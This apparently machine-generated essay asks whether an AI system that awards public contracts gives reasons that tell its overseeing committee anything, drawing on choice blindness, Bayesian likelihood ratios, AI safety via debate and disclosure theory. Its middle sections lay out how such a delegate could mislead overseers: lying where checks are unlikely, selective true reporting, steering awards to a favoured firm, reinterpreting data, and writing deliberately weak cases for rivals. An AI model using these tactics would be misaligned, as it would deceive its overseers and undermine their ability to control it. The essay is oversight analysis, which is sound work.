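# What an AI's reasons tell its overseers when it could justify any decision

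## Reasons that defend a decision and causes that produced it

People who exercise power on someone else's behalf usually have to give reasons for how they use it. Courts publish judgments, and public buyers tell losing bidders why they lost. Section 50 of the United Kingdom's *Procurement Act 2023*, for instance, requires an authority that has run a competitive tender to send an assessment summary to every supplier whose bid it assessed before it publishes notice of the award. It is natural to ask the same of an AI system that makes decisions for people, but such a system may come to argue much better than the people who read its reasons, and a good enough arguer can make a convincing case for almost anything.

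Here, a *delegate* is an AI system that makes decisions on people's behalf and gives its reasons. An *overseer* is the person or body that reviews those decisions and can reverse them or withdraw the delegate's authority.

Suppose a city lets a delegate award its contracts for things like road resurfacing, school meals and software, and requires written reasons for each award. A committee of councillors with a small staff oversees the delegate. The delegate picks a winner from the bids, and the committee receives four pages explaining the choice.

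Albania has announced something close to this. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI bot with the rank of minister, which was to manage and award all public tenders (Reuters, 2025). But Rama also said that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). Almost a year after the appointment, investigative journalists concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, and the head of the procurement agency told them that the project was still in development (Uruguay's El País, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). Rama has since announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand (Albeu, *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

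### What the committee may want to know

Say the delegate gives the resurfacing contract to Firm A instead of Firm B. The written reasons concede that A charges 4% more, and argue that A finishes on time and that its roads last longer. The committee could read those four pages with any of three questions in mind:

- Is this award acceptable?
- What caused it?
- Can the delegate be trusted with the next one?

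The committee could judge from the bids whether the award is acceptable, without knowing anything about the delegate. It could check A's completion dates and ask an engineer about the asphalt. But to learn what caused the award, it would need to know about the delegate. Durability may have been the deciding factor. The delegate may instead have a bias towards long documents, and A submitted 300 pages, or someone who configured the system may have wanted A to win.

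A decision can be acceptable even if its cause was bad, and vice versa. A corrupt official sometimes gives a contract to a briber who would have won anyway, so the award is acceptable despite the bribe. A careful official who relies on a bidder's forged safety record makes a bad award by a sound process. The cause is mostly what matters for the next contract. A bias towards long bids did no harm when the long bid came from a competent firm, but it will do harm when a wordy and incompetent firm bids.

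Procurement makes this worse because there is often more than one *defensible option*, meaning a choice whose stated reasons a competent reviewer would accept. If A and B are both defensible, the delegate can write honest-looking and even accurate reasons for either. Over fifty contracts, it could steer every close decision to the same group of firms without any single award looking wrong. An auditor might find the pattern by counting awards, but not by reading the statements one at a time.

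The Albanian case has a similar problem. When parliament ratified the new government, it watched a recorded address in which Diella's avatar disclaimed personal interests and promised decisions free of favouritism and corruption. This was a promise about what would cause its decisions. Part of Rama's pitch, in what he calls a country of cousins, was that a program has no relatives to favour, but people still operate it. Prosecutors have since charged the head of the state agency that built and runs Diella, in an investigation into rigged tenders. According to El País in Uruguay, nothing so far indicates that anyone used the Diella platform itself for irregularities. Still, the committee in the imaginary city would want to know about causes of that kind, and an argument for Firm A wouldn't reveal them.

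### Justification, explanation and rationalisation

A *justification* consists of reasons offered to show that a decision is right or acceptable. A *causal explanation* is an account of what produced the decision. The sentence "Firm A won because its roads last longer" can be both. It justifies the choice if A's roads do last longer and the city cares about that, but it explains the choice only if durability led the delegate to choose A. The sentence can easily justify the choice even when something else caused it.

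A *rationalisation* is a justification built after the decision and presented, sincerely or not, as its cause. It is awkward for an overseer because it may still be a good justification, with every fact in it true and relevant.

A stated reason is *faithful* if it accurately reports what produced the decision. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from being *plausible*, which means convincing human readers and laying out a valid path to the answer. The paper discusses the text that language models produce before a final answer, and cites several experiments in which that text left out factors that had affected the answer.

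Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar distinction for a different task, in which language models account for people's decisions. Wang separates predicting a choice and giving a sensible rationale for it from explaining it, which needs its own evidence. A system could predict well and give persuasive reasons, yet be entirely wrong about what produced the decision. Wang therefore asks anyone who claims to have an explanation to show that it does better than a weaker rival, such as reasons written by a narrator who already knows the outcome.

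This position paper is about models' accounts of human choices, not their own, but its demand applies well to the city too. The committee could give the bids and the winner's name to a second system that had no part in the award, and ask it for four pages of reasons. If the councillors cannot tell that document from the delegate's, whatever impressed them in the delegate's version was not evidence of what caused the award.

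### Reasons for choices that people did not make

The reasons people give for a decision can differ from its causes even when nobody is lying. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had *not* chosen, and then asked for the reasons behind the choice.

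The researchers counted 354 swaps after excluding two people who saw through the trick. Participants caught 46 of them (13%) on the spot, and no more than 26% when detections revealed in later interviews were included. Making the two faces less alike did not help. Unlimited time to decide helped a little, but even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they caught at most 27% of swaps as they happened. When they missed a swap, they generally explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the wrong face had. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*.

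They also compared the reasons people gave after a swap with those they gave for their real choices. Independent raters, who did not know which were which, scored both sets for certainty, specific detail and emotional engagement, and found no difference in any of these. The statements did not differ in length either. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a switch.

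Later experimenters found the effect in consumer and moral choices too, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014). Researchers now dispute whether the participants were really blind to the swaps. For *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computerised versions of the experiment with 64 people in total, measured their pupils, and afterwards asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. In the first version, which used colour photographs, participants let 138 swaps pass without comment and later identified 115 of them. Their pupils had widened at the swapped pictures whether or not they spoke up. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap during the task, eight said they had gone along with it and given reasons for the picture in front of them.

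So some of what looked like sincere error was probably compliance, though it is hard to say how much. In the version closest to the original, which used black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass, though their pupils widened in this version too. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to the card trick. The people who noticed and kept quiet mostly thought that they had pressed the wrong key, or that the switch was part of the experiment. Participants therefore gave reasons that had not caused their choices, but they were not trying to deceive anyone or cover up a bad decision.

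These results don't measure how often an AI delegate would do the same. The participants were people judging faces, with nothing at stake and no published criteria to apply. The results are still relevant to AI delegates because they show that a speaker can give fluent, specific reasons that did not cause the choice, and that a listener who has only the words may have no way to notice.

### When reasons count as evidence

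How much should four convincing pages raise the committee's confidence in the delegate? Take the hypothesis that the process behind the award was sound, in the sense that the delegate applied the city's published criteria and nothing else. The *likelihood ratio* says how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is no evidence at all. The rule for using it works with odds, that is, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 80% confidence is odds of 4 to 1:

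posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the committee's odds before it reads the reasons, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. Suppose the committee starts at 4 to 1 and a sound process leads to convincing reasons 90% of the time. The invented figures below vary only how often an *unsound* process leads to equally convincing reasons.

| Convincing reasons if the process is unsound | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after convincing reasons | Confidence after unconvincing reasons |
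|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 3 | 92% | 36% |
| 85% of the time | 1.06 | 81% | 73% |
| 90% of the time | 1 | 80% | 80% |

Reasons are evidence of a sound decision process only if they would have been less convincing had the process been unsound. In the bottom row, however well the delegate writes, the committee learns nothing from the pages, because it would have read equally good ones about Firm B.

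Choice blindness gives a rough example of a ratio near 1. The hypothesis is that the speaker really chose this face, and the observation is a confident, detailed explanation. Raters scored both sets of explanations alike, so hearing one does little to show whether the speaker really chose the face. The ratio was not exactly 1, because people were somewhat more likely to question their own motives aloud after a swap, though they did so in only 5% of those statements. A few also gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, such as praising the smile of a woman who was not smiling. Such a remark reveals the swap only to a listener who can see the photograph.

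The city can check the delegate's reasons against the bids and the completion records. If the reasons cite A's delivery dates and the dates are correct, the committee has learned something about whether the award is acceptable, however skilfully the delegate writes. It may have learned almost nothing about what caused the award. It matters which question the committee is asking, because the same four pages can have a high likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that the award is acceptable and a ratio of about 1 for a hypothesis about its cause.

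Small ratios can also compound. Twenty sets of convincing reasons with a ratio of 1.06 each would multiply the odds by about three if each set were an independent test of the process, while ratios of exactly 1 would leave the odds unchanged. But the sets would not be independent tests if they came from a delegate that was consistently good at sounding right.

One position is that a delegate which argues far better than its overseers would have defended any award equally well, like a clever arguer who learns the conclusion first and then builds the case, so its reasons are no evidence of whether it decided well. The other is that even a very able arguer finds a sound decision easier to defend than an unsound one, so good reasons are still evidence, though weaker evidence than they seem.

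Much of the disagreement is about facts. How much more persuasive are AI systems than people? Is a falsehood harder to defend than a truth, even for a skilled advocate? If an equally able system argued for Firm B, would the committee judge better, and would that still be true as both systems improved and the councillors did not? Can anyone check the cause directly, for example by removing the durability figures from A's bid and seeing whether A still wins?

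## The case that a superhuman arguer's reasons tell overseers nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, introduced the clever arguer in a 2007 essay called *The Bottom Line*. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and exactly one holds a diamond. Some outward signs are evidence of which one it is. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp. A clever arguer offers to make the case for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B bids higher. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B, leaving out the signs that favour A.

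The arguer writes the conclusion before any of the reasons, so the reasons can't change it. The conclusion depends on who paid more, and would have been the same wherever the diamond was. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a curious inquirer who lists all the signs on both boxes, works out the odds, and then writes at the bottom that B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond. That number is evidence about the diamond because different signs would have led the inquirer to a different number.

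The two sheets of paper could look much alike, and the city's committee has the same difficulty telling how its delegate reached a decision. A delegate that weighed the bids and one that settled on Firm A beforehand would both hand in four pages recommending Firm A.

The conclusion by itself can still be evidence. Yudkowsky allows that owners who think there is a better case for their box may bid more for the arguer, which would make the arguer's choice of box evidence. Similarly, if the delegate has usually chosen well, its choice of A is a reason to think well of A before anyone reads its four pages of reasons. On the pessimistic view, those pages add nothing to this evidence.

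### Why people run out of reasons

People's reasons are normally worth reading because most people can't make a good case for anything they like. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed many psychology experiments on people who wanted to reach a particular conclusion. She argued that they try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They search their memories in a biased way, without realizing that they might have been able to justify the opposite. But if they don't find enough support, they often have to accept a conclusion they dislike.

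In one experiment she describes, participants who had been talked into calling a boring task very enjoyable and exciting later rated it 1.35 on a scale that went up to 5. In another, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech disliked it less than a control group did, but they still opposed it. Vague words make it easier for people to reach the conclusion they want. People were more likely to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits, which they could define to suit themselves, than on traits for which researchers supplied specific definitions. Officials probably have similar freedom to interpret "quality" and "innovation" in a tender.

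Kunda was writing about what people can get themselves to believe, and a corrupt official doesn't have to believe his own statement. But he is just as limited in the facts and ideas he can use, and he has to satisfy a real observer instead of an imaginary one. If Firm B's last three roads cracked within a year, he will struggle to explain why B should build the fourth.

Having to give reasons can also improve a decision before anyone makes it. Kunda cites a simulated murder trial in which people who were told in advance that they would have to justify their verdicts were less swayed by whichever evidence came first. Telling them after they had seen the evidence did not help. A commenter on *Against the Bottom Line*, an online reply to Yudkowsky's essay, describes a similar effect on a hard personal decision. The commenter picked one side almost at random, spent hours defending it to imaginary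 relatives and colleagues, found this exhausting, and switched to the other side, which was easier to defend. An official who cannot think how to defend an award to Firm B may likewise drop it, but a delegate that can defend any award would never have to drop one for that reason.

### The same sum with a better arguer

Suppose the committee is 90% confident, before reading anything, that the delegate decided an award on merit, and that the delegate argues about as well as a capable human official. It can find a convincing justification, meaning one the committee would accept after its usual checks, for 95% of the awards it decides on merit and 30% of the others. These figures, like those below, are invented.

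Of 1,000 such awards, the delegate decides 900 on merit. Convincing reasons accompany 855 of those and 30 of the other 100. If the committee reads convincing reasons, its confidence that the delegate decided on merit should therefore rise from 90% to 96.6% (855 out of 885). The hour spent reading is useful because it reduces the chance that something other than merit decided the award from 10% to 3.4%.

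In another version of the example, the delegate argues far better than any person and can find convincing reasons for 99.9% of merit awards and 99% of the others.

| | Human-level arguer | Superhuman arguer |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing reasons among 900 merit awards | 855 | 899 |
| Convincing reasons among 100 other awards | 30 | 99 |
| Likelihood ratio of convincing reasons | 3.2 | 1.01 |
| Confidence after convincing reasons | 96.6% | 90.1% |
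| Awards without convincing reasons | 115 | 2 |

The committee's confidence has risen only from 90% to 90.1%, mainly because the new delegate can defend 99% of bad awards, while the old one could defend 30%. The new delegate is also a little better at defending good awards, but that hardly affects the result.

The committee also gets far fewer warnings that an award may not have been decided on merit. With the human-level arguer, 115 awards in 1,000 would have come with weak reasons. All of them would have been worth investigating, because 70 would have been decided on something other than merit. With the superhuman arguer, about two awards in 1,000 come with weak reasons.

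A committee that didn't notice the change would be worse off than one that read nothing. It would keep using the human figures, so it would feel 96.6% sure of each of the 998 awards with convincing reasons and expect about 34 of them to be bad, when in fact 99 would be.

So a lot depends on whether the superhuman arguer could realistically defend 99% of non-merit awards. If it could defend only 60%, its convincing reasons would still raise the committee's confidence from 90% to 93.7%. People who think good reasons remain evidence expect that share to stay well below 99%.

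Pessimists can point out that people can't justify every decision partly because arguments take effort to find. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the computing resources needed to produce persuasive messages, whether in a brain or a machine, as a key factor in how hard persuasion is. More computing power would ease that limit. The facts would still be an obstacle, since no amount of computing can change the fact that Firm B's old roads cracked. But an arguer could get around the facts in at least three ways.

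### Lies, selection and free choice

The delegate could lie about something that nobody can check. Suppose it claims that its analysis of 40,000 maintenance records from other cities shows that A's roads last 14 years and B's last 11. The committee's small staff can't repeat the analysis before the contract starts. Human officials can lie too, but a determined colleague can usually find out most of what they know, whereas a superhuman delegate may know a great deal that nobody else in the building does.

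Lying is also the riskiest option for a dishonest delegate. An outside engineer might redo the analysis for one award in twenty, and a single proven lie would change how the committee read every other statement. But a delegate that could predict which claims people would check could tell the truth about those and lie about the rest.

The AI could also say only true things and choose which ones to say. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a coin whose chance of heads is either two-thirds or one-third, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky asks what a listener should conclude.

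What the three reported heads show depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker decided in advance to report those three flips, however they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so the odds are 8 to 1. If the speaker reports every head and nothing else, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 1 to 16. The same true sentence can therefore be good evidence for either conclusion. A listener who knows the speaker's rule can correct for it, but the committee doesn't know the delegate's rule.

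Suppose the committee in a tender could compare two firms on 40 points, and the delegate's statement looks convincing if it lists any twelve on which the winner is ahead. A poor firm with only a 40% chance of being ahead on each point, independently of the others, will still be ahead on at least twelve about 93% of the time. A good firm with a 60% chance on each point will almost always be ahead on at least twelve. A list of twelve true advantages therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.08 for the hypothesis that the winner is the good firm.

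A human official with a week to read the bids might miss half of the weaker firm's strengths, and the short list of reasons would reveal that the firm was a poor choice. A delegate that reads everything will find every strength, so its list will be longer. If the committee asked to see all 40 comparisons, it could usually identify the better firm by counting how many each firm won, but only if someone other than the delegate had drawn up the list of comparisons.

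Finally, the delegate might be able to favor a firm without lying or omitting anything, because it is free to choose among defensible options. Suppose it awards 200 contracts, each with three equally defensible bids. Firm S made one of the three bids on 120 of them, and the delegate picks S every time. S wins 120 contracts, whereas an even-handed choice would have given it about 40.

Each of those 120 statements could be complete, accurate and sound, and could admit the weaknesses of S's bid and praise the other two. Even a fact-checker with unlimited time would find nothing wrong. A delegate with no favourite that happened to settle on S could have given the same reasons, so the likelihood ratio is 1. It would still be 1 if the councillors became much better at judging arguments, so they would learn more by counting S's wins.

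Favouring S does harm even if every award is acceptable. Other firms lose about 80 contracts to which they had as good a claim as S, and some may stop bidding. If somebody set the delegate up to favour S, that person has taken control of much of the city's spending. And when a contract comes up for which S is a bad choice, the committee will already have 120 good-looking awards to S on file.

A human official could favour S in the same way, but a superhuman arguer can get reviewers to accept a wider range of bids. If it can make a respectable case for the fourth-best and fifth-best bids, it can pick S more than 120 times. It can also keep its reasons consistent. An official who praises S for its low price in March and for its durability in May, when S was the most expensive bidder, risks raising suspicion. A delegate that remembers all its earlier statements could look for a real difference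 between the two contracts that justifies both choices.

### Interpretations chosen after the facts are in

In the examples so far, the delegate chooses what to report or which bid to pick, but it can also choose how to interpret the facts. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) describes a persuader who cannot hide or alter any data and can only offer the listener an interpretation of the record they both see. The listener adopts that interpretation if it makes the record at least as probable as the listener's default interpretation does. Among the interpretations that pass this test, the persuader offers the one that serves her best, even if another fits the data better.

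Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know the chance that the sixth will succeed, and at first considers every success rate equally likely. If the investor assumes, correctly, that the entrepreneur's success rate has never changed, the five results imply a 57% chance. But a persuader who wants the investment argues that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three results count, which raises the chance to 80%.

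The persuader's false account also fits the record better than the true one. The probability of exactly this sequence of results was 1.7% under the true account and 8.3%, about five times as high, under the false one. An investor who picks whichever account fits best will therefore pick the false one, even when the true one is available.

Part of that advantage comes from choosing the turning point after seeing where the successes began. A change could have happened at any of four places in the record, and averaged over all four, the idea that something changed fits only about 2.3 times as well as the idea that nothing did. A careful listener would use this smaller number, because the persuader would have put the turning point somewhere else if the results had been different. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume, but do not show, that listeners make no such correction, though they point out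 that even social scientists find it hard to correct for this kind of freedom in their own work.

Their persuader can't make people believe whatever she likes. An interpretation that fits the record well makes the record unsurprising, and unsurprising data shouldn't move anyone's beliefs far. They derive a ceiling:

highest belief she can induce = prior belief ÷ probability of the record under the listener's own interpretation

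For instance, suppose an investor thinks 20% of managed funds are good, and that a good fund has high returns in 75% of years and a bad one in 25%. One fund had high returns last year, which he would have given a 35% chance. A broker can raise his belief that the fund is good to 57% at most, which is 20% divided by 35%. If he had thought only 10% of funds were good, the ceiling would have been 33%.

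The ceiling may not protect the committee much. It is low when the listener already has a good explanation for the data, but hundreds of pages of bids, references and site reports are hard to explain in detail. In the start-up example, a persuader could lead a listener willing to consider any interpretation to expect success with 99% probability. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also show that more data can help the persuader if the data are open to interpretation, while unambiguous data restrict her. Requiring firms to submit their delivery dates would therefore help the committee, but another hundred pages about each firm's "culture of innovation" might help the delegate.

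Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory on people. Advisers and investors looked at ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company that had changed its chief executive once. The adviser gave the investor a date for the change and the likelihood of success before and after it. Advisers with an incentive to make investors too optimistic or too pessimistic moved investors' beliefs away from the truth, even when both sides knew the adviser had no extra information. These advisers adjusted the rest of the story, such as the date of the change, to fit the record.

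In one part of the experiment, investors saw an adviser's story next to the true account and had to say which was closer to the truth. They picked the adviser's story 49% of the time. None of the three interventions meant to protect investors moved the average investor closer to the truth.

These advisers were ordinary people, so the result doesn't show what a superhuman arguer could do, but it suggests that an arguer might not need to be superhuman to mislead people in this way. The experiment also had a right answer, because the researchers had generated the company's results themselves. An award often has no right answer to check the delegate's story against, which makes the committee's job harder than the investors'. But the committee can telephone a company's customers, which the investors couldn't do.

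The committee might protect itself to some extent by withholding some of the evidence until the delegate has given its reasons. But Aina's *Tailored Stories* extends the theory to persuaders who supply their interpretations without knowing what the listener will observe.

### Whether this would discredit every argument

If skilful arguing makes reasons worthless, it seems that anyone could dismiss an able opponent as a clever arguer. Yudkowsky ends *The Bottom Line* by warning that "my opponent is a clever arguer" is itself a clever argument for people determined to keep their present beliefs. A clever arguer can still be right. If the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

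Yudkowsky adds in the later essay that it matters how much the listener already knows. People who are annoyed by an argument against their own side usually know the subject, including the best points in their favour. They have no reason to think the speaker is hiding others, so they should take the argument seriously. The blue stamp on box B is still evidence. But people hearing about a question for the first time, and from only one side, should worry about what the speaker has left out.

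A committee that oversees a superhuman delegate will usually know much less about the case than the delegate does. The councillors have read only the four pages that the delegate wrote for them, while the delegate has read everything. Yudkowsky's caution applies to arguments between people who both know the case, but much less to the delegate's statements.

Another commenter on *Against the Bottom Line* objects that a mathematical proof is no less correct because someone set out to prove that particular theorem. That is true. A false theorem has no valid proof, so a proof that survives checking has a very high likelihood ratio in the theorem's favor, however clever or biased its author was. The same goes, less strongly, for a delivery date that the committee has looked up. The pessimist can accept this, because the pessimist claims only that the committee should stop treating its own feeling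 of being convinced as evidence. Most of a procurement statement consists of weighing price against durability and experience against risk, and no one can check that line by line like a proof.

People already follow a rule like this in some areas. Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously right, then finding the rebuttals obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. The blogger stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks. They were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of the arguments that had seemed nearly proven had to be wrong. He concluded that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, people should ignore how convincing an argument sounds and keep their prior beliefs. He applies this only to notoriously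 deceptive subjects that he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most others.

The committee could try the same thing by asking the delegate to make the best case it can for each bidder in turn. If every case convinces the councillors, they will have a rough idea of how close their own figure is to 99%. They should then go back to being 90% confident in the award. Their confidence shouldn't fall below that, because a delegate that had decided on merit would also have written four convincing pages.

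## The case that good reasons remain evidence

The delegate might fail that test. If the committee asked it to argue for each of four bidders, it might write two strong cases, a fair one, and a weak one for the firm whose roads cracked. The committee would then know that the delegate's reasons get worse when the bid is worse, however well it argues. People who think good reasons remain evidence expect something like this. Some of their arguments hold up better than others against a superhuman arguer.

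### Bad conclusions are hard to defend

The simplest argument is that a convincing case for a falsehood is hard to build. The blog post *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) applies this to Yudkowsky's clever arguer, who writes the conclusion first. That arguer still has to find a convincing case, and for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources won't find one. For example, an excellent defence lawyer struggles when a camera filmed the client climbing out of the window.

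On this view, true conclusions have a *truth advantage*, meaning they are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones. dkl9 adds that listeners who often hear convincing cases for falsehoods must be letting the wrong things convince them. If the councillors insisted on completion dates instead of accepting phrases like "proven quality", the delegate would have convincing reasons for fewer bad awards.

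The argument relies on "ordinary resources", but a superhuman delegate has extraordinary ones. The delegate that can defend 99% of bad awards has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, so its reasons are still weak evidence and not zero, as the essay's title has it. But the committee would need about 265 convincing statements, each an independent test, to go from 90% to 99% confidence. With the human-level arguer, two would nearly be enough.

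The argument also has no force when Firms A and B are both defensible, because the delegate then has nothing false to defend.

### Truth under challenge

A false case may look sound until somebody answers it. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the blogger Scott Alexander calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right. He considers rhetoric, documentaries and violence symmetric because they work equally well for either side, so the side that is right wins with them only by luck.

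Alexander attaches a lot of conditions. He claims the advantage for ideal circumstances in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and admits that these may never occur. Even for a debate that might be productive, he sets five minimum standards:

- Two people with opposing views talk and listen to each other.
- Both chose to take part, hoping to get something out of it.
- They respect each other, assume they are about equally intelligent, and accept that they may be wrong.
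- Nobody is keeping score or cheering.
- They agree on the subject and stick to it.

A committee reading four pages from a superhuman delegate hears no opposing speaker and is far less intelligent than the delegate. The same blogger can praise debate and also tell people to ignore convincing pseudohistory, which may be because someone reading Velikovsky's book alone also has no one arguing the other side.

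Alexander also expects the advantage to be small. He describes truth as a weak signal, which many trustworthy people might detect by averaging their readings. Averaging helps when people make different mistakes, but it would help less if every councillor read the same four pages, since a misleading passage could lead them all to the same mistake.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives a more exact version of this argument. The three researchers, then at the AI company OpenAI, propose training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human *judge*, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. Their central claim is that lying in such a *debate* is harder than refuting a lie. OpenAI explained the intuition with pictures of handwritten digits, in which the debaters reveal one pixel at a time. A picture of a 6 is more likely to contain pixels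 that convincingly show a 6 than pixels that convincingly show some other digit.

The refuter has an advantage because he only has to find one flaw. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over how many prime numbers there are below some large number, but the same procedure would catch the delegate that lied about 40,000 maintenance records. Suppose it gives a false figure for the total years of service in those records, and a second AI system, which has also read them, disputes it:

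1. The delegate must give a separate total for each half of the records. If the overall total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too.
2. The opponent names a false half, and the delegate must split that half in the same way.
3. After at most 16 splits, they disagree about a single road, and the committee telephones the city that owns it.

The councillors never read the 40,000 records. They add up some pairs of numbers and make one call.

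Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical version. Suppose the judge can only do computations whose length grows as a fixed power of the size of the question. Such a judge can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single system's answers. If two systems debate and both play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with similarly limited memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, and say that whether lying is harder in any particular setting is an empirical question.

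Proponents of debate acknowledge that it has other requirements. The debaters must be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. The judge must see some evidence that nobody can fake. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. The judge must also be good enough at judging, though people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Finally, the procedure works perfectly when considerations combine as simply as years of service add up, but it may not work otherwise. For example, nobody has a formula for adding a firm's experience to its price.

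The argument must also end. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an online essay, concedes that if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, no human judge can tell honest from dishonest play. One commenter suggested assuming that such replies run out. The author preferred to assume only that they are harder to find during training. Either way, debate depends on the truth advantage, so the theory can't be used to prove that the advantage exists.

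In the 2018 scheme, the honest debater might have needed an impossible amount of computing to defend the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents procedures in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount, even against a dishonest opponent that can use exponentially more.

But all this helps a committee only if the delegate faces an equally able opponent. When a delegate writes its four pages alone, no one is there to ask it to split the records in half.

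### What a sceptical reader can learn from silence

Economists have shown that a sceptical reader can sometimes get the relevant facts without hearing from an opponent. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the outcome. These people can withhold information, but they can't gain by faking it because it is verifiable. If the decision-maker thinks strategically, and knows which facts matter and what the interested party wants, one such party may be enough to reveal everything relevant.

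Suppose that Firm A finished 90%, 70%, 50% or 30% of its past jobs on time, and that the committee considers these equally likely. The delegate knows the figure and wants its award to A to stand. If the delegate leaves the figure out of its statement, the committee might assume the average, which is 60%. But the delegate would then have disclosed a figure of 90% or 70%, so an omitted figure must be 50% or 30%, which average 40%. In that case the delegate would do better to disclose a figure of 50%. An omitted figure must therefore be 30%, and the delegate gains nothing by leaving it out.

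This reasoning works only if the committee knows that the delegate has an on-time figure and could have disclosed it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) describes a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace costs less over its lifetime than some competing models. A sceptical buyer will ask about the models that aren't on the chart, but only if he knows they exist.

Milgrom and Roberts find that when decision-makers are naive or badly informed, even competition between interested parties is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant information. A committee overseeing a superhuman delegate is likely to be badly informed in two ways. It may not know which of a thousand facts matter, or that the delegate favours Firm S.

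Competition could still help the city. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for knowledge and sophistication. Firm B wants the contract as much as A does, and it knows about roads, so the committee could show B the delegate's statement and ask what is missing. B might not argue as well as the delegate, but it would probably notice if the statement left out A's worst project.

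### A weak case from a strong arguer

Weak reasons can inform the committee in the same way that missing ones do. Most arguers lead with their best points, so if those points are poor, the rest are probably worse. Yudkowsky half-jokes that nobody can trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* describes a brilliant correspondent who kept sending links in defence of a movement. The blogger came to think less of the movement, reasoning that if even this man couldn't defend it well, probably nobody could.

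The effect can be strong enough to make good arguments for a claim count as evidence against it. In *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), the writer Gwern posted an online chat in which a participant called nshepperd worked out an example. Every argument for a claim has a quality score. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, centred on 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. An arguer has ten arguments and presents the best four, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07.

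All four are better than the average argument for a true claim. If the arguer had picked them at random, they would favour the claim with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. But the listener also knows that the other six arguments scored below 1.07. An argument has a 73% chance of scoring that low if the claim is false and a 54% chance if it is true, so each argument left out multiplies the ratio by about 0.74:

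likelihood ratio = 2.34 × 0.744^(number of arguments left out)

If an arguer presents four better-than-average arguments for a claim and leaves out six, the likelihood ratio is 0.40, and a committee that was 90% sure of the claim should drop to 78%. If the arguer had only six arguments to choose from, the same four would have a ratio of 1.29 and count in the claim's favour. With seven or more to choose from, they count against it.

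A superhuman delegate presumably has far more than seven arguments to choose from, so the committee should expect a much better case from it than from an official. An unconvincing statement from the delegate that can defend 99% of bad awards should cut the committee's confidence from 90% to about 47%. This warning is very useful, but the committee would get it from this delegate only about twice in 1,000 awards.

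The inference also depends on how able the arguer is and whether they are trying. *Biased information as anti-information* quotes Garrett Jones, who says he stayed a Mormon so long partly because the arguments he heard against Mormonism were ridiculously bad. He had looked for the strongest ones, and found that the more intelligent people were on the Mormon side. An able delegate that wants bidder A to win could also write a brilliant case for A and a deliberately dull one for B. A committee that has it argue for every bidder could then mistake the dull case for a sign of a poor bid.

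### What an audit adds

So far the councillors have mostly judged how good the reasons are. Their staff could also check whether the claims in a statement are true.

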